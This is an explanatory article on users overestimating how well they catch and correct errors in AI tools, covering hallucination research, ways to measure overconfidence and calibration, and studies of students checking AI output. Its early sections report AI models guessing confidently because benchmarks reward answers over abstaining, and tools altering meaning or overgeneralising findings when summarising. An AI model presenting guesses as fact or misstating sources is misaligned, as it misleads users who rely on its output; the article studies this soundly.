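# Users' overestimation of their ability to detect and correct errors in AI tools

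## What users have to judge when they check AI work

People overestimate their ability to detect and correct errors in AI tools when they think they catch more of a tool's mistakes than they do. AI tools here means systems built on large language models that people use to find, summarise, draft or revise text. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the "deep research" products that search the web and return a long report with citations. All of these tools make mistakes, and the usual remedy is a notice telling users to check the output. How much the notice protects users depends on how well they check and whether they know how well they check.

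In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher asks an AI tool to summarise the literature on afternoon naps and memory in older adults. A few minutes later she has four pages of clean prose and thirty references. She is a competent psychologist but not a sleep specialist, and she sets aside an afternoon to check the draft before it goes into a grant application.

### Why a fluent sentence can be false

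A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word in a text is. It writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing (pretraining), then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Pretraining favours text that resembles the training text. True sentences resemble it, but so do many false ones, which read just as smoothly. Hallucination is the usual word for false or invented content that an AI tool presents as fact.

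Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, worked out which facts a model is most likely to get wrong. They use the model as a classifier, which labels a statement "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability and "invalid" if less. They prove that, under conditions that pretraining tends to produce, a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this classification. So a model will produce falsehoods wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, even if its training text contained no errors. A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong,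 because capitals appear often in the text.

Citation details seem more like birthdays than capitals. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a plausible title with a university and a year, but none got the title or the year right.

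Later training removes many such errors. Kalai and colleagues partly blame scoring for the rest. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that declines when unsure. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it declined more often.

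Sources disagree about whether hallucination could ever be eliminated, partly because they define it differently. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, relays a proof that every computable model departs from the correct output on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the Kalai work, says hallucination is not inevitable because a model can abstain. The proof counts "I don't know" as a departure from the correct output, even though that answer does not mislead the user.

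Models in late 2026 differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it fails to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%, which is the share of its failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none, not the share of all its answers that are false. When two tools lack the same piece of knowledge, the researcher may get no answer from one and a wrong answer from the other.

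### What can be wrong with the draft

Invented references are the most notorious error and probably the easiest to catch, since users only have to check whether the work exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not load and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, so they probably never existed. This is not quite a count of invented works, because a model can give a wrong address for a real paper. Other dead links had once led to real pages. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking program, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%. Many invented references still go uncaught, and Yin (2026), in *LLM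 hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 of them.

Errors are harder to catch when a cited paper is real but does not support the sentence citing it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models on research questions and compared each cited claim with its source. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. More searching lowered that share. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 79% when the model could use its tools twice to 17% when it could use them 150 times. An AI judge did the scoring, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. It failed a claim when the source was silent or unclear as well as when the source contradicted it, so many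 of the failures may be true statements with the wrong citation. Still, a researcher who clicks through thirty links and sees thirty relevant papers has checked only that the links work and the topics match, which the tools usually get right, and not whether the papers support the claims.

Revision carries a similar risk. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues in which AI tools changed the meaning of the text when asked only to correct grammar.

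Users also have to judge whether a conclusion goes further than its evidence. Suppose a study found that forty healthy retirees recalled more words on the evening after a nap, and the draft says "napping improves memory in older adults". The source is real and on topic, and nothing in the sentence looks odd. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts and found this kind of overgeneralisation in 26% to 73% of cases for three of the ten models, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. The models were those of early 2025, so the rates may have changed. Many papers are behind paywalls, so a tool may have only the abstract to work from, which probably contributes to the problem.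 *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a model rated a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, though that study covered only one model and one publisher.

Unlike all of these, faulty reasoning may be detectable without a source. The draft might claim that two studies agree even though it describes one as measuring word recall and the other as measuring reaction time. In a simpler example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Other reasoning errors are harder to notice. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests whether models follow a constraint stated in the question when a familiar association suggests a different answer. A reader who shares that association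 could easily accept the wrong answer.

Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page marks them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which three models, asked to find the articles on a topic, missed more than 60% of the relevant literature. The tool may also simply list what it does find. *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026) describes AI-generated reviews as piled-up summaries that lack the patterns and contradictions a specialist would draw out. If the draft leaves out the three largest trials on naps, the researcher can discover this by knowing the field or by repeating the search she used the tool to avoid.

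A user's past experience with a tool may not help her much either. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced mistakes through three open-source deep research systems, counting missing and incomplete citations as well as invented content. Steps that condensed a single document had errors in roughly 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled, but in one system, the step that summarised all the documents from a search had errors in 62%. Someone who tests a tool by having it summarise one paper she knows well may therefore underestimate how often it makes mistakes when it summarises many.

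### Earlier research on people who monitor machines

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described plant operators who are left to watch for rare failures once a machine does the routine work. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens, and the skills operators would need to step in fade with disuse. Requiring them to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Two terms from this research recur in work on AI. Complacency is watching a usually reliable system too little. Automation bias is relying on an aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, so that one overlooks what the aid overlooked or follows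 it when it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay with three AI tools in its byline, extends the idea to everyday AI use. Stein argues that pilots and physicians can usually recognise an implausible output, whereas many users of AI tools ask about things they do not know and cannot picture a good answer. The essay offers no new data, but the point seems right, and it fits the researcher, who is outside her speciality. Complacency and automation bias describe what people do with a machine's output, whereas overestimation is a belief about their own ability, so an operator may be complacent and still know that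 he is barely looking.

### Spotting errors and spotting AI writing

Recognising that a text came from an AI tool is a different skill from finding its errors. The researcher already knows where her draft came from, so she needs only the second skill to check it. A teacher might learn to sort AI essays from student essays very accurately and still not notice that reference 17 does not exist. A sleep specialist could strike out every false claim in the same text without suspecting that a model wrote it. Tests of the two skills also have different correct answers, since AI text can be accurate and human text can be full of mistakes. Poor scores at guessing authorship therefore do not measure how many factual errors people miss.

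### Three beliefs

A researcher checking an AI tool's draft may hold three beliefs: that the tool is accurate, that her own final answer is right, and that she would catch and fix any error the tool made. She might express any of these as "I'm confident about this", but any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

A user might believe that an AI-generated draft with ten errors is nearly flawless, but check every claim out of habit, confident that she will find any errors. If she finds and corrects all ten, she has overestimated the tool's accuracy but correctly judged both her ability to check its work and the soundness of the final draft.

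Or suppose she expects about ten errors, trusts herself to find them, and does. She then adds a sentence from memory about a trial she read years ago, but she gets its result backwards, and this changes her conclusion. Her answer is wrong because of her own mistake, even though she judged the tool and her checking correctly.

Now suppose she expects about ten errors and expects to remove nearly all of them, but removes only four. The other six are wrong sample sizes and a finding credited to the wrong team. None of them affects her conclusion that naps help a little, which happens to be correct. She estimated the number of errors well and reached the right conclusion, but she overestimated her ability to correct the errors.

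Only this last mistake is overestimating one's ability to catch and correct errors, and a survey about trust in AI would not detect it. Someone who says "these things get stuff wrong all the time, that's why I read everything twice" distrusts the tool but may overestimate how well their reading catches its errors.

Showing that a user overestimates her ability to catch errors in AI work requires measuring both how many errors she believes she caught and how many she actually caught on the same task. If the work contains ten errors and she correctly identifies four, her catch rate is 40%. That is poor, but it doesn't show that she overestimates herself. If she says "I found about four, there must be more", her estimate is accurate, but if she says nine, she overestimates. A colleague who catches eight and guesses five underestimates, despite missing two. High confidence doesn't prove overestimation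 without the actual count either, since some people who say they catch nearly everything may be correct.

A person's self-rating and test score also have to measure the same ability. Someone who says "I'm good at spotting AI mistakes" is describing their usual work, perhaps with sources at hand and plenty of time, so a low score on a ten-minute medical quiz does not refute the claim. Detection and correction also have to be measured separately. A researcher who notices that a sample size looks off and replaces it with another wrong number has detected the error but not corrected it, so any claim about her ability to correct errors has to be checked against the finished text.

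## How overestimation is measured

Suppose the psychologist with the draft on naps takes part in an experiment. The experimenters give her an AI-written text of 40 short passages. They have put one error into each of 12 passages and checked that the other 28 are sound. She marks every passage she thinks is wrong. Then they take the text away and tell her that it contained 12 errors. When they ask how many she caught, she says ten.

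| | Marked as wrong | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with an error | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Sound passages | 3 | 25 | 28 |

These invented numbers are enough to work through most of the measures that researchers use. (She marked only nine passages, so she cannot have caught ten errors. She would have noticed this with the text in front of her, but she answered from a general impression.)

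### Estimated and actual scores

The most direct measure subtracts what she did from what she thinks she did:

overestimation = errors she believes she caught − errors she caught = 10 − 6 = 4

A user who thinks she found ten of 12 errors but found only six has overestimated her performance by four errors, or 33 percentage points. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes overestimation from two other kinds of overconfidence. Overplacement means wrongly believing that one did better than other people. Overprecision means being too sure that one's belief is accurate, as the user would be if she were 95% certain that she had found between nine and eleven errors. By Moore and Healy's count, 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

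To measure overplacement, experimenters also need the other participants' scores and the participant's guess about those scores. Suppose the others caught four errors on average, and she guesses they caught about eleven. She then thinks she did slightly worse than they did when she did better, so she overestimates her score but underplaces herself. According to Moore and Healy, this combination is typical of hard tasks, while on easy tasks people tend to underestimate their scores and overplace themselves. For example, people rate themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. In one study they cite, participants on average put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6%. A user who says that others are probably better at spotting AI mistakes may therefore still greatly overestimate how many she catches.

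Moore and Healy's explanation does not require vanity. After a task, people have only a rough impression of how it went, so they combine it with what they expected beforehand:

estimate = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression of the score

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. If the psychologist expected to catch eleven errors, had the accurate impression afterwards that she had caught six, and gave her expectation a weight of 0.8, her estimate would be ten. People know even less about how others did, so their estimates of other people's scores stay even closer to their original expectation. The psychologist could therefore overestimate her score by reasoning sensibly from an expectation that was far too high.

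Group averages can hide such gaps. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 Americans to predict the winners of football games and estimate how many they would get right. The participants got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%, so as a group they were slightly underconfident. But individual estimates missed by 15.7 points on average, some too high and some too low. In the same way, a colleague who caught ten errors and guessed six would cancel out the psychologist's overestimation. Studies should report the average size of individual gaps as well as their average direction.

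### Confidence in each judgement

The experimenters could also ask, after each passage, how likely she thinks it is that her verdict is right, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). Of her 40 verdicts, 31 are right: the six errors she marked and the 25 sound passages she left alone. That is 77.5%. Suppose her confidence averages 90%:

mean confidence − accuracy = 90 − 77.5 = 12.5 points

This is much smaller than the 33 points above, even though the person and the text are the same. Most of her correct verdicts come from leaving sound passages unmarked, and a reader who marked nothing would be right 70% of the time. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (2026) describes both a single overall estimate and item-by-item ratings as ways to evaluate calibration. When the task is to find errors, however, the two methods can give very different results. Averaging confidence over all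 passages can make serious overestimation look mild, unless the study also reports confidence and accuracy for the flawed passages alone.

Moore and Healy have another objection to asking people to rate their confidence in each answer, as 74% of the studies of overestimation did. A user who is too sure that her verdict on a passage is right overestimates her performance and is also too certain of what she knows. Researchers can't separate these two errors using her rating, but they can if she estimates her performance over the whole text.

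Ratings per item do allow the experimenters to draw a calibration curve. They group her verdicts by stated confidence and work out how many in each group were right:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

On a graph of the share of judgments that are correct against stated confidence, a perfectly calibrated person's points would fall on the diagonal. This user's points all fall below it, and they are furthest below where she is certain. The overall gap of 12.5 percentage points does not show that her overconfidence is greatest there, which matters in practice because she is unlikely to recheck a passage she feels certain about.

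Calibration concerns the level of her confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity concerns whether she is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, and Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how to measure it separately from calibration. If only "100%" counts as high confidence, 17 of her 31 right verdicts (55%) and 3 of her 9 wrong ones (33%) qualify. If 90% counts too, the shares rise to 81% and 56%. The experimenters plot each pair of shares as a point, join the points into a curve from the bottom left corner of the graph to the top right, and measure the area underneath, which is 0.64 for her. This means that if they drew one right and one wrong verdict at random, the right one would have the higher confidence 64% of the time, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 would mean that her confidence did not help predict which verdicts were right, and an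 area of 1 would mean that it separated right verdicts from wrong ones perfectly.

If she lowers every rating by 12.5 points, her average confidence matches her accuracy exactly, but the area is still 0.64. The area does not depend on whether someone generally prefers high or low ratings, which *Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021) names as a key advantage. Someone with perfect calibration and an area of 0.5 would know how many mistakes she had made, but her ratings would not help her find them.

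In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on large sets of data from simple two-choice tasks and found that the area depends strongly on how well people do the task. Readers with an easier text may therefore seem better at judging their own performance. Rahnev also recommends at least 100 judgements per person. With 100, scores from two halves of a person's data correlated at 0.86 on average across the measures, but with 50 they correlated at only 0.42. Forty passages are too few to score one reader's sensitivity, though a study could still compare groups of readers.

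Fleming and Lau recommend a ratio that compares a person's sensitivity with that of an ideal observer who does the task equally well. Rahnev found that this ratio depends only weakly on task performance, but that the same person's scores varied a lot from day to day, even when based on 400 judgements.

Some studies instead use the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and hers is 0.18. Fleming and Lau show how to split the score into parts. In her case, 0.174 reflects only how often she was right. Miscalibration adds 0.016, and her ability to give different ratings to right and wrong verdicts subtracts 0.011. A Brier score can therefore mostly measure knowledge. Zhang and Abdullah (2026) have this problem in *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making*, where they measured "metacognitive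 calibration" as a Brier score on eight factual questions about a chatbot's recommendations. They found that relying on the chatbot was associated with better decisions only among people who scored well. Those people may have been better at judging their own accuracy, or they may have known more about the recommendations.

### Catching errors without marking everything

A reader who tossed a coin for each passage would, on average, mark 6 of the 12 errors and 14 of the 28 sound passages. That reader would match the psychologist's catch rate with no skill, so a catch rate means little without the number of false alarms, which are sound passages marked as errors.

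Signal detection theory uses both. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain it, every item produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind. Here that would be how suspicious a passage looks. Flawed passages look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, and she marks a passage when her suspicion passes a threshold. Two formulas separate her ability from her threshold:

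d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the catch rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, where 0.5 becomes 0 and smaller proportions become negative. Her hit rate is 6/12 = 0.50, which has a z of 0. Her false-alarm rate is 3/28 = 0.107, which has a z of −1.24. So d′ is 1.24 and c is 0.62.

The value of d′ measures how much more suspicious she finds the average flawed passage than the average sound one, in standard deviations. The coin-tosser's d′ is 0. The value of c measures where she sets her threshold for marking a passage, and a positive value means she is reluctant to mark. If she lowered her threshold until c was 0, with the same d′, she would catch about nine errors instead of six and raise seven or eight false alarms instead of three. Her low catch rate is therefore partly due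 to caution, which she could change without learning anything about sleep.

Stanislaw and Todorov give examples in which this distinction changed what people did. Factory quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold moves and not because they get worse at telling good items from bad. Radiologists were disturbed that colleagues read the same X-ray differently, until they learned that different thresholds were part of the reason. They then adopted a two-step routine in which they go through all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

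These formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for flawed and sound passages, which cannot be tested with simple marks. They also break down if a reader catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to each total, which would lower her d′ to 1.17. Small numbers of errors are a more serious problem. With six catches out of 12, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a study of people who received wrong classifications from an AI system, had fewer trials with wrong advice than with right advice, and its statistical model allowed for the resulting difference in certainty.

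Neither d′ nor c measures overestimation. She would have the same values if she believed she had caught two errors.

### Where the errors come from

Experimenters who plant errors in a text know how many it contains, provided they have also checked the rest of it, particularly if a language model wrote it. They can also choose the kinds of error to plant, such as invented references or overgeneralised findings. To calculate a false-alarm rate, they have to divide the text into passages so that they can count the sound ones. The main doubt is whether planted errors resemble a model's own, because a clumsy insertion may stand out from the surrounding prose more than a hallucination would.

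In other studies, researchers make the AI tool give a wrong answer and record whether people accept it. This is closer to the situation of a user who asks a question and acts on the reply. But someone who rejects a wrong answer has not necessarily found the mistake, since she may reject everything the tool produces. Researchers therefore need to include right answers as well, and preferably ask participants what was wrong.

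Naturally occurring errors are the most realistic, but someone has to find them all to make the answer key. An incomplete key can make a good reader look less able and more overconfident than she is. Suppose experts found the 12 errors in the psychologist's text but missed three others, which she flagged and which were counted as her three false alarms. She has then caught nine of 15 errors, and her estimate of ten is only one too high.

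A general self-rating is the easiest measure to collect. A user might rate her ability to find AI mistakes as 8 out of 10, but an 8 does not correspond to any number of errors. Fleming and Lau add that a single rating cannot show whether someone is generally reluctant to rate herself low or really cannot tell how well she performed. Separate ratings for each passage can show this, but with forty passages they interrupt the reading forty times, and a person who has to judge every passage probably reads more carefully than she would in her normal work.

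The best design for studying this overestimation would probably combine several of these methods. Cash and colleagues collected a confidence rating for each prediction and an overall estimate at the end. A study of error checking could plant errors and collect the same two measures, but it would also have to collect participants' corrections.

### When errors are too common or too rare

In the invented text, 30% of the passages contain an error. That rate is not extreme for citations that fail to support their claims, given the rates Onweller and colleagues found, but it would be unrealistically high for errors about well-known facts.

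Suppose only 20 passages in 1,000 are wrong and she keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates. She catches ten errors and raises about 105 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten of her marks is right, compared with six out of nine in the experiment. After a few days of fruitless checking, she would probably raise her threshold, and her catch rate would fall even if her ability did not. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) lists target frequency, instructions and rewards among the things experimenters change to shift people's thresholds. So a catch rate from a text full of errors probably overstates the share she would catch when errors are rare, particularly if the experimenters have told her that there are errors.

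Making errors rare also makes it harder to tell why people miss them. Skinner and Giesbrecht discuss tasks in which people watch for rare events and detect fewer of them as time passes. People may have become worse at telling events from non-events, which should raise false alarms, or stricter about reporting an event, which should lower them. But when false alarms are already very rare, they cannot fall noticeably, so researchers cannot tell which has happened. A realistic study of rare errors therefore needs a very long text or a great many readers.

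### Measuring satisfaction, trust or general skill instead

Many studies of AI use measure how satisfied people are, how much they trust the tool or how skilled they feel, rather than counting errors. Zhang and Abdullah's data show that satisfaction can be a poor measure of performance. In their first experiment, 286 people in China made an investment decision with a chatbot's help, and the researchers scored each decision by how close it came to the choice of a panel of financial planners. Going along with the chatbot without much thought predicted satisfaction fairly well (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) but decision quality only weakly (0.14). Careful evaluation of the advice predicted somewhat better decisions (0.19) but no greater satisfaction.

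Measuring this overestimation requires comparing how many errors users think they catch with how many they actually catch. Asking how much they trust the tool doesn't measure their confidence in their own checking, and a rating of their general skill has no matching score to compare it with. When people solve law-school reasoning questions with an AI tool and guess how many they got right, the difference between their guess and their score covers their final answers rather than the errors they caught.

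Research on second-language learning with AI has rarely measured the accuracy of such self-judgements. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* (Yi, Chen and Wang, 2026) reviewed 60 studies, published between January 2016 and May 2026, of how language learners monitor and regulate their own thinking when they use AI. Only one measured whether learners judged themselves accurately. It asked them to judge their learning item by item, tested them on the same items, and reported the average gap between judgements and test results, a calibration curve and a measure of sensitivity. Its AI system diagnosed learners' weaknesses and did not generate text. Of the 56 studies published after the release of ChatGPT, 66% relied on self-report alone. The review covers only second-language learning, so its figures do not show how common such measurement is in research on professionals, scientists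 or writers.

### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves most. As *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (2022) recounts, they divided participants into four groups by test score and compared each group's average estimate with its average result. The lowest group guessed far too high, while the top group, if anything, guessed too low. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice its absence. For AI tools, this would mean that the users who miss the most errors are also the least aware of missing them.

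Part of this pattern would appear even if everyone judged their own ability equally well. Suppose two readers would each catch six of the 12 errors on average. One is unlucky and catches four, the other is lucky and catches eight, and both guess that they caught seven. When readers are sorted by score, the unlucky one lands near the bottom and seems to overestimate by three, while the lucky one lands near the top and seems to underestimate by one. This is regression to the mean, which occurs here because extreme scores partly reflect luck that self-estimates do not fully track. Luck affects the result twice, because the analysis uses the same score to sort the readers and to check their guesses.

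The limits of the scale add to the effect, because a reader who catches none of the 12 errors can only be wrong by guessing too high, and one who catches all 12 can only be wrong by guessing too low. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) accounts for the pattern with a tobit model, a type of regression for quantities that cannot go beyond a limit.

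Researchers disagree about how much of the effect these explanations account for. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* (2020) argues that regression does not fully explain it, citing two of Kruger and Dunning's own experiments and later work by Ehrlinger and colleagues. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) did not find strong evidence of the effect in that domain.

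A study of AI errors could group readers by how many of the odd-numbered errors they catch and measure their overestimation on the even-numbered ones, so that the same luck does not affect both measures. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) measured skill and overestimation on separate blocks of trials, and less skilled people still overestimated more, with a correlation of −0.43 between skill and the error in their estimates of their own scores. Using separate blocks does not remove the effect of noise in the self-estimates. When the researchers separated the effects of performance and self-knowledge, performance accounted for nearly all of the pattern, and self-knowledge contributed nothing or slightly reduced it. This is the strongest evidence here against the double burden, the idea that less skilled people are also worse at judging their own performance, though it does not come from people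 checking AI output.

To test the double burden directly, Fleming and Lau suggest collecting a confidence rating for each judgement and calculating sensitivity relative to task performance, because weak performers will give noisier ratings even if their self-knowledge is as good as anyone's. The text should also be neither so easy nor so hard that many readers get the highest or lowest possible score.

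The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect is about who overestimates most, and a group can overestimate whether or not the effect is real. If a hundred readers catch six errors on average but believe they caught ten, regression to the mean cannot explain the difference, because good and bad luck largely cancel out in the average of a large group.

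## Errors people catch and how well they judge their own checking

### What users say about their checking

In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate, especially on subjects they knew. One participant judged accuracy by whether the wording seemed "weird". In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), just under half of students' comments on how they recognise hallucinations mentioned illogical, inconsistent or unexpected answers. Nearly a fifth mentioned answers that were too long, too general or off the point.

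These cues would help users catch nonsense, but not the wrong sample size in the draft on naps, which is neither illogical nor unexpected. Users also remember only the errors they noticed, so someone who recalls catching five hallucinations may have encountered five or fifty. Some users realise this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure participants said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Nobody can say much more than that without checking every answer, so the 18% were probably too sure of themselves.

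### How many errors people catch

Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, ran a real experiment much like the invented one with the psychologist. They randomly assigned 744 third-year students of e-commerce at a Chinese university to four ways of writing reports:

- The AI tool wrote a draft, and the student evaluated and revised it.
- The student wrote a draft, the AI tool evaluated it, and the student revised it.
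- The student wrote a draft, the AI tool revised it, and the student accepted or rejected each change and gave a reason.
- The student did everything without AI.

The tool was Qwen 3.0, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with web search turned off. Each student wrote four graded reports of 2,500 to 3,000 words over four weeks of the course. In the sixth week everyone worked without AI, and 639 students completed the final tests.

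In one of these tests, every student read the same AI-generated report of about 1,200 words, in which the researchers had planted 12 errors. Four were citation errors (references to works that do not exist, or real works credited with conclusions they did not reach). Four were logical fallacies, such as reversed causation, and four were conclusions that the data did not support. Students had to mark and explain each error they found within a time limit. A mark counted as a catch only if the explanation identified the planted error, and the analysis adjusted for false alarms.

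On average, students caught 53.9% of the errors, or about six and a half out of 12. The three kinds of error were about equally hard to catch, with catch rates between 52.9% and 55.5%. Students who had practised evaluating AI drafts for four rounds caught 61.2%, about one error more than the other three groups, which caught between 50.8% and 52.5%.

Students who had accepted or rejected the tool's changes were no better at finding errors than students who had never used AI in the course, although their later reports were as good as those of students who had evaluated AI drafts. The first group had judged only the tool's proposed changes and had never searched a whole AI text for mistakes. Fan and Chang think this may explain the result, but note that the groups also differed in other ways, such as how much AI text they had read.

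Students who habitually left judgements to AI caught fewer errors. Each extra point on a five-point scale measuring this habit was associated with a catch rate 4.2 percentage points lower, or half an error fewer. Even in the group that was supposed to evaluate the AI drafts, an average of 28% of students' prompts asked the tool to judge for them.

Fan and Chang first tried out the errors on a small group, aiming for catch rates between 20% and 80%, and rewrote those that were far too easy or too hard, so the 53.9% average does not measure the share of errors students catch in their everyday work. The comparison between the groups is more informative than the average because everyone searched the same text.

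Engineering students did much better on a shorter test. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students four multiple-choice physics problems, each with an answer and a brief explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and asked whether each solution was correct.

| Problem | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who judged it correctly |
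|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 36 of 38 (94.7%) |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 of 38 (68.4%) |

Together, the students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 cases (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). The paper at one point describes them as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but these counts and the paper's own discussion show the opposite. Pooling all the verdicts gives a c of about −0.3, so these students leaned towards marking solutions as wrong, whereas the psychologist was reluctant to do so.

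The high catch rate is not very surprising, because the students had taken courses in the subject and could work out each answer themselves. Being asked four times in a survey whether a solution was correct also gave them good reason to be suspicious. The psychologist, by contrast, can't use reasoning alone to work out how many retirees took part in a trial.

In a third study, most students missed an error in an AI tool's answer even though the question counted toward their grade. In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, Dang and Nguyen tested 211 second-year economics and management students at a British business school, and only 20% identified the false information. They report in an article for Innovation News Network, *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, that the question was worth 15% of the assessment grade and that the instructions told students to judge the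 answer's content and ignore its style. The answer came from ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. Newer tools may not make the same mistake, but that matters less here than in a study of how often tools err, because the students' task was to find an existing error.

Students who had stronger academic records, wrote better or were more sceptical of AI were more likely to find the error. Skill at applying memorised knowledge helped less. After the students received feedback, those who had missed the error did as well on the final exam as those who had found it. The 20% is a share of students, not of errors, and a single hard question could produce it.

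The success rates in the three studies were about 92%, 54% and 20%. Deutsch and Oca also cite a study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in which participants missed errors in nearly 40% of cases. These figures come from different people and tasks, so they are not evidence that engineers check better than economists. They do mean that a user who says "I catch most of the mistakes" may be right about one kind of work and badly wrong about another. A user who has learned to trust her checking on problems she can solve herself could easily trust it as much on a literature review.

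Readers can also catch more errors without getting better at telling errors from correct text. In the dissertation *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) tested how well readers notice inconsistencies in AI-generated passages. Readers who saw the words at 100 per minute caught more inconsistencies than those who saw them at 600, but they were also more inclined to mark text as wrong, and they were no better at telling inconsistent text from consistent text. In another experiment, it made no difference whether readers believed that a person or an AI tool had written the passage.

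### Whether self-judgements follow performance

Fan and Chang also asked students how satisfied they were with their own output and how good they thought it was. Satisfaction was unrelated to the catch rate (a correlation of 0.015, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and the sample was large enough to rule out a correlation stronger than 0.10 in either direction. Self-rated quality had a correlation of 0.08 with the catch rate, but this disappeared after they adjusted for the students' group and earlier writing ability.

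A student's satisfaction with her work is therefore not a reliable sign that she is good at finding errors. But a close relationship would have been surprising, because the students rated their own writing, while the planted errors were in a report that the researchers gave them. Even for their own writing, students' quality ratings correlated only weakly with independent raters' marks (0.10).

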